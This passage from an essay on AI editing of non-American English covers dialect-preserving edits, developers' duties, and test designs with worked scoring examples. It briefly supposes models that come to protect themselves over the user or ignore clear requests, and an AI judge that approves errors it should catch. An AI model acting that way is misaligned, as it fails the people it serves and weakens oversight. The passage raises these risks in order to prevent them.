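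Guessing from a name would be worse, because a British-born doctor named Adeyemi may never have written in Nigerian English. The audits also found that language models associate some dialects with negative traits, so a model that labels the writer's group may treat the writer differently in other ways.

The third policy rarely requires the model to label the user. To leave "not on seat" alone, the model only has to recognise the phrase as established usage somewhere and check that it fits the sentence. It doesn't have to decide that the user is Nigerian. If a phrase could be either a mistake or a dialect feature and the difference matters, the model can ask.

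Saved preferences can also help. In October OpenAI added guidance on using past conversations and memories. Mowshowitz summarises it as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. A journalist in Lagos who once asked for American spelling in an article for an American magazine may not want it in next week's column, so the model could remember which publication the preference was for.

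### What a model owes everyone else

Each of these requests can be reasonable even if their combined effect is bad. If every other applicant sounds like a native speaker, an applicant who doesn't will stand out more. This is the harm to others in the earlier illustrative calculation.

If the model left a few Indian phrases in the nurse's letter to help keep written English varied, it would put her interview at risk without her knowledge, and mostly for other people's benefit.

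OpenAI rules out something like this on principle. Its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If models followed or ignored instructions based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a vast number of people. This is a good argument against secretly weakening someone's letter, but a weaker one for ignoring the combined effect, because OpenAI has to choose a default, and that is also a decision made for a vast number of people.

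When two versions would serve the user equally well, a fair compromise is to let the wider effect decide, so the model should prefer the one that keeps more of the user's own wording. When one version would clearly serve the user better, the model should provide it. The model should also draw on the details in each person's draft instead of giving every letter the same opening, so that ten thousand nurses could get fluent letters that still differ from one another.

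Developers owe the public more than their models do, because they can act without giving the nurse a worse letter or sacrificing any other user. They can improve their models' understanding of less common language varieties, so that fewer people need to switch. They can give extra weight in training to writing that people produced without AI, so that heavy users of chatbots still influence the shared style. They can also measure whether their products are making people's writing more alike.

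### Training and testing for restraint

Writing the third policy into a behaviour specification wouldn't be enough. Developers often train models by having people compare two responses and choose the better one. If the people comparing edits know only American English, many will choose the version without "not on seat", and the model will learn to remove it. The reviewers should include people who use the variety at work, and they should see the request and the intended reader along with the draft.

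Narrow training can also have broad effects. Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Similarly, a model trained to comment on language prejudice in every reply might start lecturing on other subjects, and one trained never to change a dialect might start ignoring clear requests. It would be safer to train the model on examples that pair the same draft with several requests and show how the right edit differs for each, and why.

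Models don't always follow their specifications, so the results need testing. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. OpenAI released its own test suite in March 2026, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

A similar suite for language could change one thing at a time.

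| What changes | What stays the same | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The request, from "fix my grammar" to "make me sound native" | The draft | Established usages that the model alters |
| The variety of English in a question | The question's meaning | Correct answers and unrequested corrections |
| The writer's name or country | The draft and the request | Differences between the edits |
| The operator's instruction, from "correct errors" to "use American English" | The staff email | Changes beyond the instruction |
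| The subject, from a recipe to a job application | The writer's variety and the request | Unrequested remarks about language norms |

The first test needs two scores, one for errors corrected and one for established usages changed. Suppose Nigerian editors mark 100 errors and 200 established usages in a set of drafts. Model A corrects 95 of the errors but also changes 80 of the usages. Model B corrects 90 errors and changes ten usages. A test that counted only corrected errors would favour Model A by 95 per cent to 90, even though it changed 40 per cent of the usages the editors considered correct, compared with 5 per cent for Model B. For drafts submitted with the request "make me sound native", a higher second score should count in a model's favour, because a model that leaves most of the usages in place has not followed the request.

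Each test should also check whether the edit preserved the meaning. Someone who hasn't seen the original could answer factual questions about the edited version, such as how many births the nurse assisted at and whether she led them. For opinion essays, the reader could rate how strongly the writer supports each claim. These checks would be more reliable than comparing embeddings.

Researchers could measure the effect on a whole group by having a model edit 1,000 drafts and calculating the drafts' average similarity before and after. Some increase is unavoidable when people ask for standard English, so the researchers could compare the model's edits with those of careful human editors who received the same requests. If the model's versions were much more alike than the editors', the extra similarity would come from the model's habits rather than from what people wanted.

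Nigerian editors should score at least a sample of the responses by hand, even if an AI model scores all of them. *SpecEval* used models from the same developer to judge whether responses complied, which is cheap and works for many rules. But two models with similar training may both treat "not on seat" as an error, and the judge would then approve the overcorrection that the test was meant to find. The developer should publish how often the editors disagreed with the AI judge.

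The drafts should include hard cases too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. "Bring" for "brought" is an obvious case, but "enable us finish" is not. If Nigerian editors split evenly over that phrase, the test shouldn't count either version as wrong, and the most useful reply would probably leave the phrase alone and mention that some readers expect "enable us to finish".
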